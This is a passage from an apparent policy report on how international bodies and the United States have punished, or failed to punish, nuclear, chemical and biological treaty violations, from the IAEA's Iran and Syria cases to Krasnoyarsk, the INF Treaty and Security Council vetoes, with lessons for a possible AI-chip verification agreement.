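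The United States published its intelligence in April 2008, and Syria let inspectors visit the site once, that June. They found traces of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused further visits. Nearly three years later, the Director General reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Council. The Council discussed the matter in private the next month and took no action. Russia and China had voted against the finding and saw no reason to act on a building that no longer existed.

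They had a point, because there was no programme left for sanctions to stop. But the Council also failed to punish Syria for secretly building a reactor or for three years of obstruction. A government studying the case would have concluded that an Israeli air strike was a much greater threat than a vote by the Board. Progress on the outstanding questions began only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government agreed to give inspectors access to the suspected sites.

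Israel did not admit responsibility for the attack until 2018. Its silence let Assad pretend that little had happened, which may also have kept the attack from leading to a war.

### Iran: sanctions, a deal and two wars

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or, if they enrich the uranium further, material for a bomb. In June 2003 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it had processed that material.

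The Board avoided the word "non-compliance" for more than two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a pause in Iran's enrichment. The negotiations broke down in August 2005, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance the next month. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, which Kittrie ranked among the weakest it had enacted. He blamed the long delay and the mild penalty for encouraging other would-be proliferators. In early 2006, Iran was running a single group of 164 centrifuges. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000, despite several more rounds of UN sanctions and much harsher American and European measures against its oil trade and banks.

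Even so, sanctions helped bring about the most detailed restrictions Iran has accepted. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all of its enriched uranium and admitted inspectors to places they had not been able to visit regularly. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. Although the agency reported that Iran was keeping within the limits, President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

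The second finding, on 12 June 2025, mainly concerned traces of uranium that inspectors had found at sites Iran had never declared. They had spent years asking Iran to explain the traces. The sponsors of the resolution later said they had "deliberated for years" before acting, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and the United States struck the main nuclear sites nine days after that.

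The finding probably did little to cause the attack, although the timing suggests that the attack was a penalty for the violation. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, and the UN Security Council never authorised the use of force. Israel justified the attack by what Iran might soon do with its uranium. The finding made the attack easier to defend abroad, and Iran has accused the agency of helping to prepare the way for it.

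The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating and left inspectors unable to track Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has been unable to check. In September 2025 the European parties to the 2015 deal used its snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions. This brought six earlier Security Council resolutions back into effect, including their ban on all enrichment, as the UK government reminded the Board that November.

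On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave several reasons, including the nuclear programme, Iran's missiles and the massacre of protesters that winter. Iran fired on American allies in the region and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June, which would have had Iran at least dilute its enriched uranium while Washington waived some sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July.

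The IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026 for the breach it had found fifteen months earlier. Two wars had taken place in between. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against. Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China could veto it.

By early December the conflict had not been settled. The agency had been unable to enter the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the quarter before the Board's November meeting it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran told it in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The inspectors did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran had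 declared just before the strikes of 2025. Iran had also ruled out sending its uranium abroad, according to the International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

Iran has therefore suffered more for its nuclear programme than any country since Iraq. Other governments will have noticed, but it is harder to say what they concluded. Some may have decided that the programme was not worth the risk. Others may have noted that Iran was attacked after stopping short of a weapon, while North Korea went on to build one and was not attacked.

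### South Korea and Egypt: were friends treated more gently?

The agency's staff also reported South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005, and the Board made no finding against either. South Korea is an American ally, and Egypt has long received American military aid.

South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, in one case to 77 per cent. The government disclosed the laser work in August 2004, after accepting stricter inspection rules that would probably have exposed it. Egypt failed to declare various small uranium experiments, which IAEA staff detected partly through papers that Egyptian scientists had published. The Board expressed concern in both cases but took no further action.

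The Board had good reasons to be lenient. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, both governments cooperated, and inspectors found no sign that the work had continued. The Board was also patient with Iran at first, even though Iran was not an American ally.

Romania's 100 milligrams of plutonium were no more threatening than South Korea's uranium, and Romania cooperated just as fully, yet the Board treated only Romania's case as non-compliance. The most likely explanation is that Romania's new government did not mind a finding against the dictator it had replaced, while South Korea's government would have minded a great deal. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, an article in a strategic studies journal, argues that Iran tried to exploit such inconsistencies in how the agency had reported on Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt. Favouring friends can therefore do harm even when the violation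 is trivial, because a worse offender will later cite the lenient treatment.

These cases suggest that the Board can choose to overlook a technical breach by a friendly country, though two small cases cannot establish how it would treat an ally that ran a serious weapons programme. Under a chip agreement, a broken seal might be put down to careless maintenance in a South Korean or Dutch data centre but lead to a formal complaint in a Chinese one.

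### What separated the punished from the unpunished

Five of the seven findings concerned governments that denied the violation or obstructed the inspectors. The Security Council imposed new sanctions within two years in only one of these cases, Iran in 2005. Iraq was already under an embargo. The Council sanctioned North Korea only after that country tested a bomb, and it never sanctioned Syria. The sanctions on Iran were restored in 2025 through a procedure in the earlier nuclear deal that did not depend on the IAEA Board's finding.

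Having a protector on the Security Council made the largest difference to whether a state was sanctioned. China shielded North Korea in 1993 and 2003, and Russia and China shielded Syria. Between 2006 and 2010, Russia and China were annoyed enough with Iran to let resolutions through, though they weakened the texts first. But a veto did not protect against military force, and neither country fought to defend Syria's reactor or Iran's enrichment plants.

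Whether a country was attacked depended on how it could retaliate. Iraq's army was beaten, and Syria had little to gain from a war with Israel. By June 2025 Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had relied on to deter an attack. North Korea could threaten Seoul even before it had a nuclear weapon. Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed that a militarily weak country can still do great harm to the world economy, a danger the attackers had discounted.

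The speed of the programme also mattered. North Korea had probably separated enough plutonium for a bomb or two before the first finding, and it conducted a nuclear test less than four years after expelling the inspectors. Iran advanced slowly for two decades and stopped short of building a weapon, which gave its opponents time to organise sanctions and later to plan an attack. Israel struck the Syrian reactor before it started up. Chip violations would leave much less time to respond than most of these cases did, because a large training run can finish in months.

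There are too few cases to separate these causes cleanly. North Korea had a protector, a means of retaliation and a head start, and any one of them might have been enough.

### The states that never cheated

Like the four cases that Koch and colleagues studied, this list of violators leaves out any government that considered cheating and decided against it. A poor record of punishing violators is therefore compatible with strong deterrence of everyone else. Suppose that 100 governments are tempted to cheat. Ninety correctly expect that they would be punished, so they comply. The other ten have powerful protectors, so they cheat, and only one of them is punished. The punishment rate among violators is one in ten, but if all 100 had cheated, 91 would have been punished.

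The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument some support. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Kittrie counts six nuclear-armed states in 1970 and seven in 1995, after the addition of India, while membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rose from 43 to 181. He gives the treaty much of the credit.

But fear of a finding cannot explain most of that success, because the Board made none until 1991. Many governments never wanted a bomb, could not afford one or relied on an ally's. The clearest cases of deterrence came from pressure outside the agency. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan if they continued with plans to produce plutonium, and both backed down. They depended on the United States for their defence and much of their trade, and they had reason to believe the threat.

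Some violations are also missing from the record because quiet pressure ended them. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer be sure that fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use. He did not accuse either government of a breach, and the agency's annual report did not name them. Findlay writes that both governments agreed to additional safeguards at those reactors within about nine months, although each continued nuclear work elsewhere that the agency had no right to inspect.

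Libya is a partial example of the same kind. Years of sanctions, imposed mostly over terrorism, made Muammar Gaddafi keen to repair relations with the West. Kittrie includes Libya among the countries whose nuclear programmes were impeded by sanctions. Eight years after Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea publicly cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

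Where pressure visibly stopped a government, that government usually depended on the country applying the pressure or badly wanted something from it. The omitted cases are good evidence that a chip agreement could deter small and medium-sized states that rely on the United States or its allies for chips, and often for security. They are much weaker evidence about China and no evidence about the United States, which usually made the threats.

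## American responses to Soviet and Russian treaty violations

If inspectors caught China tampering with governed chips, the United States would be accusing a nuclear power that it could not safely attack. It has been in that position many times with Moscow. Since 1984 American presidents have regularly reported to Congress on Soviet and then Russian breaches of arms agreements. They have responded with quiet protests, public pressure, sanctions, matching restrictions and withdrawal from treaties. Only one of the cases below ended with Moscow giving up everything it had gained.

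### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Large radars would be the slowest part of such a defence to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outwards. In July 1983 American analysts spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, with a receiver building that would eventually stand 82 metres tall. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

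Soviet planners wanted the Krasnoyarsk radar to close a gap in their early-warning coverage. A lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost without the necessary roads and railways. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes two former Soviet officials who recalled that the defence minister and the General Staff chose the inland site mainly to save money. Pentagon officials suspected the radar was also meant to guide interceptors, but members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought it poorly suited to that.

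The United States was quick to accuse the Soviet Union. By 5 August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) had already criticised the Reagan administration for its silence. American officials raised the issue of the radar privately within a few months, and in January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that it was "almost certainly" a violation. He dropped the qualification a year later. Soviet diplomats said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but even critics of Reagan's policy did not believe them. Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who handled defence matters, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty.

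Washington insisted throughout that the radar had to come down. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, tried to get something in return. His government first offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That would have constrained Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev then proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The Americans refused each offer but looked for ways to spare Moscow some embarrassment. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested letting the Soviets reuse part of their investment and pairing the demolition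 with a joint statement on the treaty.

The pressure peaked at a review of the treaty in August 1988. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the U.S. government said the radar made it "impossible to conclude any future arms agreements" on long-range nuclear weapons or missile defence. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which could have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. By February 1993, workers had reduced the receiver building from 19 storeys to five, and Washington had agreed to let Russia turn the remains into a furniture factory.

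The American threat was less firm than it sounded. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing. By 1990 President George H. W. Bush had privately decided to sign the strategic arms treaty, START, once dismantling had made reasonable progress. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that senior officials ever considered economic sanctions.

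Reagan did take one military step in response to Soviet violations in general. The United States had never ratified SALT II, a 1979 agreement limiting long-range missiles and bombers, but it had kept to the limits on condition that the Soviet Union did too. Reagan accused the Soviets of testing a second new type of missile, when the agreement allowed only one, and of encrypting test data that the Americans needed to check compliance. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits, and that November it exceeded them by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. He promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union. This was a restorative measure, and it did not lead the Soviets to give up the new missile.

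Koch and colleagues credit the radar's removal first to American persistence and second to Gorbachev's arrival. The dates suggest that the two deserve more equal credit. Before 1985, American pressure produced only the Soviet story that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty, lower military spending and more control over his generals, so he stood to lose something by keeping the radar. But he spent four years trying to trade it for concessions, and he would probably have kept at least part of it if the United States had given way.

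It also helped that the radar was impossible to hide and took years to build. The Soviets gave it up before it ever operated, whereas a government might already have trained a model on tampered chips by the time it surrendered them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and producing biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union was already secretly expanding its own programme when it ratified the convention in 1975. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with more than 40 institutes and plants, where scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

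American suspicions hardened in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. According to slides from CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were destroying détente. In January 1984 Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, but he had too little evidence to force it to respond.

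Much better evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In May 1990, American and British diplomats confronted the Soviet government but said they wanted to settle the matter privately. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. According to CISSM, the two governments held back because they did not want to weaken him while Soviet republics were breaking away and hardliners were gaining influence. The political change that helped to remove the radar therefore made the West reluctant to press Gorbachev over a much graver violation.

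Gorbachev let American and British experts visit four institutes in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of plague laboratories on the pretext of quarantine, and said that machines for milling dried bacteria were for grinding salt. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation and ordered an end to the programme. That September the three governments announced what became known as the trilateral process. Under the terms described in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia would open its civilian biological sites to visits at any time, and its military sites once the three had agreed on procedures.

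American and British teams visited four more sites, in October 1993 and January 1994. Russia insisted on return visits, and a minister later told the UK Parliament that Russian officials had been to three American sites and one British one in early 1994. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to persuade it to admit the Russians. The episode turned the American drug industry against such inspections and contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a plan to verify the convention. If the United States demanded to inspect Chinese data centres, China might likewise ask to inspect American ones, and AI companies would probably object as strongly as Pfizer did.

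The visits never extended to Russia's military laboratories. Russian negotiators wanted to settle a long list of definitions and rules first, and demanded access to American military laboratories abroad. The talks tapered off after meetings in London and Moscow in 1994, and ended with a letter from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

Washington imposed no penalty, and in the 1990s it helped pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. This was a sensible way to stop them from selling their skills, but it was unlikely to deter future violators. Moscow did lose part of what it had gained. The Soviet military destroyed its stockpiles and removed its weapon-filling machines between 1989 and 1991. The Politburo had begun discussing this in 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, because it expected inspections under a future treaty on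 chemical weapons. Some Biopreparat sites later switched to civilian work, partly because they had run out of money. The State Department still concluded in 2005 that Russia had an offensive programme (Arms Control Association, 2005), and its 2025 report again raised concerns about Russian biological research (The Washington Times, 2025).

### The INF Treaty: punishment or release?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. By late 2011 American officials were worried about Russian tests of a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. They raised their concerns with Russia several times in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused it of violating the treaty. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough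 to break the treaty.

Some American politicians wanted to withdraw from the INF Treaty at once. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, argued that this would do Moscow "a big favor". The United States did not need the banned missiles because it already had similar ones on ships and aircraft. Russia had complained for a decade that it needed them but had stayed in the treaty, presumably because it feared the diplomatic consequences of leaving. An American withdrawal would let Russia deploy the missile without facing those consequences.

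Acton wanted a response that would make the missile less useful. He proposed that the United States give Russia about six months to correct the violation, then test airships carrying radar over an Eastern European ally, where they could detect cruise missiles. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States could keep the airships there and add more interceptors. In October 2015, one of the airships broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, trailing a cable that cut power lines. The army later abandoned the programme.

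Thomas Moore, a former Republican arms control adviser in the Senate, argued for a harder line in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*. He pointed out that Reagan had obtained the treaty by deploying new missiles in Europe while negotiating. The Soviet Union then withdrew four warheads for every one the United States withdrew. Moore thought acting as if the limit still held after Russia had broken it would discredit arms control. But he too opposed cancelling the treaty at that point, because only the country with a banned missile would benefit.

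Moore also rejected the comparison with Krasnoyarsk, which others were using to argue for patience. He wrote that the Soviets had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than the Americans did, while it was unclear that Russia wanted the INF Treaty at all. This point matters more than the disagreement about airships, because threatening to end a treaty can deter only a government that wants to keep it.

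The Obama administration kept pressing Russia through diplomacy, but by early 2017 Russia had begun deploying the missile. That December, BIS added two Russian arms makers, Novator and Titan-Barrikady, to its Entity List. Both worked mainly for the Russian military, and the listing did not stop the deployment. The Trump administration also began developing a missile of its own. In February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal, and it left the treaty on 2 August. Supporters of withdrawal argued that the treaty now bound only the United States, and that China, which had never joined, could build large numbers of such missiles.

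These were reasonable arguments for leaving, but withdrawal did not punish Russia, which kept the missile and no longer had to deny breaking the rules. Krepon suspected Russia's generals had wanted to escape the treaty since Gorbachev signed it, and thought Trump's decision had let them share the blame. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had also been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine.

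Russia did face some consequences later. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines and announced plans to station such missiles in Germany. But Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, so it is hard to say how much of the German plan was a response to the old violation. On balance, withdrawal freed Russia more than it punished it, much as Acton had predicted.

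### Open Skies and New START

In two other disputes, the United States responded to Russian restrictions with similar ones. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In 2014 Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. The United States formally found a violation in 2017 and limited Russian flights over Hawaii from January 2018. It left the treaty in November 2020, over the objections of European members that had fewer satellites and relied on the flights more. Russia left a year later without lifting its restriction.

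New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia observed it for years while breaking other agreements. In 2020 the State Department reported Russian failures to comply with nine agreements, according to The Washington Times (2020). FAS, an association of scientists, noted that the department still found Russia in full compliance with New START. This suggests that Russia chose which agreements to break and kept one that served its interests.

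In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped admitting American inspectors under the New START treaty, and in January 2023 the State Department found it in violation. Russia suspended the treaty the next month but promised to stay within the numerical limits. In March the United States stopped supplying its twice-yearly detailed data. In June it also stopped sending notifications and data from missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) describes the American steps as proportionate and reversible, and says the United States still observed the limits on weapons.

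The exchange was formally equal but probably hurt the United States more. Acton had warned in 2014 that Russian analysts could follow American nuclear forces by reading the newspapers, while the United States depended on inspections to understand Russia's. The United States even kept publishing its overall weapon totals after Russia stopped providing its own, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Publishes Nuclear Weapons Numbers as Russia Ignores Treaty Obligations*.

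New START expired on 5 February 2026 with Russia still in violation. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits while the two countries negotiated, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new approach that included China. In July, the Russian state media report *New START Treaty Not Extended* (Sputnik, 2026) carried a Russian ambassador's claim that Washington was to blame for the treaty's end. In September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks had still not begun. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not open negotiations.

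### The Salisbury poisoning

The United States came closest to punishing a violation in a case involving chemical weapons. On 4 March 2018, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia within days. By the end of the month, the United States had expelled 60 Russian officials, and more than 20 other countries had also expelled Russian officials. Russia expelled similar numbers in return.

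A 1991 law also required American sanctions once the government determined that a country had used chemical weapons. The State Department made that determination about Russia in August 2018, and Washington then stopped licensing many exports of security-sensitive goods to Russia, with exceptions for space cooperation and aviation safety. The law called for a second set of sanctions three months later unless Russia gave assurances and admitted inspectors. Russia did neither, but the administration waited until August 2019 to bar American banks from buying new Russian government bonds or lending to the Russian state in currencies other than the rouble.

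The delay shows that a supposedly mandatory penalty can still leave much discretion. The sanctions left Russia free to borrow in roubles, and they did not make it give up its chemical weapons. In August 2020 Russian agents poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok, and the United States imposed further sanctions the next year. By 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services had concluded that it was "standard practice" for Russian troops in Ukraine to use tear gas and the choking agent chloropicrin, according to IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. Stricker (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, argued that a new European finding on Navalny's death in prison might oblige the United States to decide again whether to impose sanctions.

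### What Moscow lost

| Violation | Detected | Publicly accused | Did Moscow lose the gain? | Did it suffer more than that? | Time from detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984 | Yes | Very little | 6 years to admission; almost 10 to near-demolition |
| SALT II missile and encryption | By 1983 | January 1984 | No | Very little | About 3 years to the American response |
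| Biological weapons | Suspected by 1979; much better evidence in 1989 | 1984 | Partly | No | 17 years from Sverdlovsk to the last letter |
| INF missile | By 2011 | July 2014 | No | A little | About 6 years to sanctions; 8 to withdrawal |
| Open Skies flight limit | 2014 | 2017 | No | No | About 4 years to matching limits; 6 to withdrawal |
| New START inspections | August 2022 | January 2023 | Partly: it lost access to American data and sites | No | 7 to 10 months |
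| Salisbury poisoning | March 2018 | March 2018 | Nothing to return | Yes, modestly | Weeks to expulsions; 5 to 17 months to sanctions |

Washington usually responded in some way, so the probability of enforcement looks high if any response counts as a penalty. But in the earlier formula, a violator that keeps its whole gain and loses nothing else is as well off as if nobody had caught it, however certain the response. Several of these cases come close to that. The penalty after Salisbury clearly did more than return Russia to its starting point, but it was still too mild to prevent another poisoning two years later.

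Washington responded fastest with measures it could take alone and with little sacrifice, such as expelling diplomats or withholding data, but these also hurt Moscow the least. Getting the radar dismantled took much longer because Moscow had to do it, and Moscow agreed only when it wanted a treaty that the United States alone could provide. A chip agreement might give the United States similar leverage if China still wanted American chips badly enough when inspectors caught it tampering.

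## Veto holders and other powerful states as violators

The United States could not expect the UN Security Council to penalize Soviet or Russian violations, because Moscow could veto any penalty. China, France, Britain and the United States also have vetoes. The five permanent members can use them to protect friendly governments as well as themselves, so the Council cannot punish the countries most capable of building advanced AI.

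### Voting on one's own case

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, with no permanent member voting against it. An abstention does not block it. Procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. The Council can therefore discuss a permanent member's violation over that member's objection, but the member can still veto any action.

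Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which concerns peaceful settlement. An accused state may still vote on whether to impose sanctions or authorise force, because those powers fall under Chapter VII.

Governments have mostly stopped observing the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain, even where it applies. The last member to abstain under it was Argentina in 1960, according to *In Hindsight* (2014) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. Chappell and Svoboda (2022), in *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?*, recount that in 1983 the Soviet Union vetoed an investigation into its shooting down of a Korean airliner. Russia vetoed a resolution on its annexation of Crimea in 2014, and no Council member challenged its right to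 vote. Western governments have also voted on matters involving themselves. France, Britain and the United States all voted on a 1992 resolution about Libya's role in airliner bombings, although Libya argued that they were parties to the dispute. In November 2022 the same three voted against a Russian proposal to investigate American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine, which meant the United States voted on a complaint against itself. The proposal would have failed anyway, because only China supported Russia.

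The founders of the UN intended the veto to be this broad. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China sponsored the conference that wrote the Charter, and they argued in a statement reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 27* that permanent members could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. They also wanted a veto over investigations, since an inquiry might begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. This makes some sense, because a Council that ordered its members to punish a nuclear power might start a war or, more probably, be ignored.

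### Getting rid of the investigators

Russia has twice used its veto to end an investigation that embarrassed a friendly government. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia supported its creation despite being the Syrian government's main ally. The team investigated 11 attacks and attributed four to the government and two to Islamic State, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*.

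In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over these attacks. On 24 October, 11 Security Council members voted to renew the team's mandate, but Russia vetoed the renewal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Two days later the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed another renewal on 16 November, and its own alternative won only four votes, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for 30 more days, and the investigation closed.

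Russia had one reasonable complaint, that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous. But closing the investigation did not correct that.

The second case concerned the UN sanctions on North Korea. Since 2009 a panel of eight experts had studied how countries were breaking them and suggested people and companies to add to the sanctions list. The panel could not punish anyone, and for 14 years the Council renewed it unanimously. On 28 March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The American delegate said the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for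 Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

Russia called the North Korean sanctions panel biased. It had asked for the sanctions themselves to lapse after a year unless the Council renewed them, according to *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024). Russia could then have ended them by vetoing the renewal. The United States refused, and the sanctions remain legally binding.

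In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work outside the UN. A Council resolution had required governments to send North Korean workers home by 2019, but MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimated that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries. Most were in China, and another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia. The estimates are wide partly because the team depends on its members' information and public sources.

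The old panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss. Some Council members feel that the new team lacks the authority of a body the Council appointed, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The team's work has had some effect, though on governments that were already willing to punish North Korea. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the team's members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers. In June a human rights group in Seoul said North Korean coal exports had rebounded through shipping networks in China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*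 (2026).

A chip agreement could avoid part of this problem by giving its inspectors a permanent mandate in the treaty, like the IAEA's. If the Security Council had to renew the mandate, a permanent member could veto the renewal after inspectors reported violations by that member or a country it protects.

### Rulings that nobody could enforce

No state can veto a court's judgment, but courts need others to carry their judgments out. In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States abandoned the proceedings in January 1985, after the Court decided it could hear the case. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed compensation.

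Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved another $100 million for the contras, and the judgment did not stop the money. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment, as the Charter allows the winner of a case to do, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to three, but could not compel it. Congress stopped military aid to the contras in 1988, after a scandal over secret funding had weakened President Reagan. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim for compensation.

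China did not need a veto to ignore an international ruling against it. The Philippines had brought a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in July 2016 five arbitrators unanimously rejected China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, called the award null and void and kept the artificial islands it had built. The Philippines' new president, Rodrigo Duterte, chose not to press the ruling because he hoped for Chinese investment. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., invoked it again, and the United States and Japan now cite it when they object to Chinese actions at sea. The award therefore helped to justify a later response, although it did not force any state to respond.

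### Snapback

Diplomats have tried to design penalties that a veto cannot stop. Snapback does this by requiring Council members to agree to keep sanctions lifted, rather than to agree to impose them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, set out four steps for snapback.

1. A state that belongs to the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
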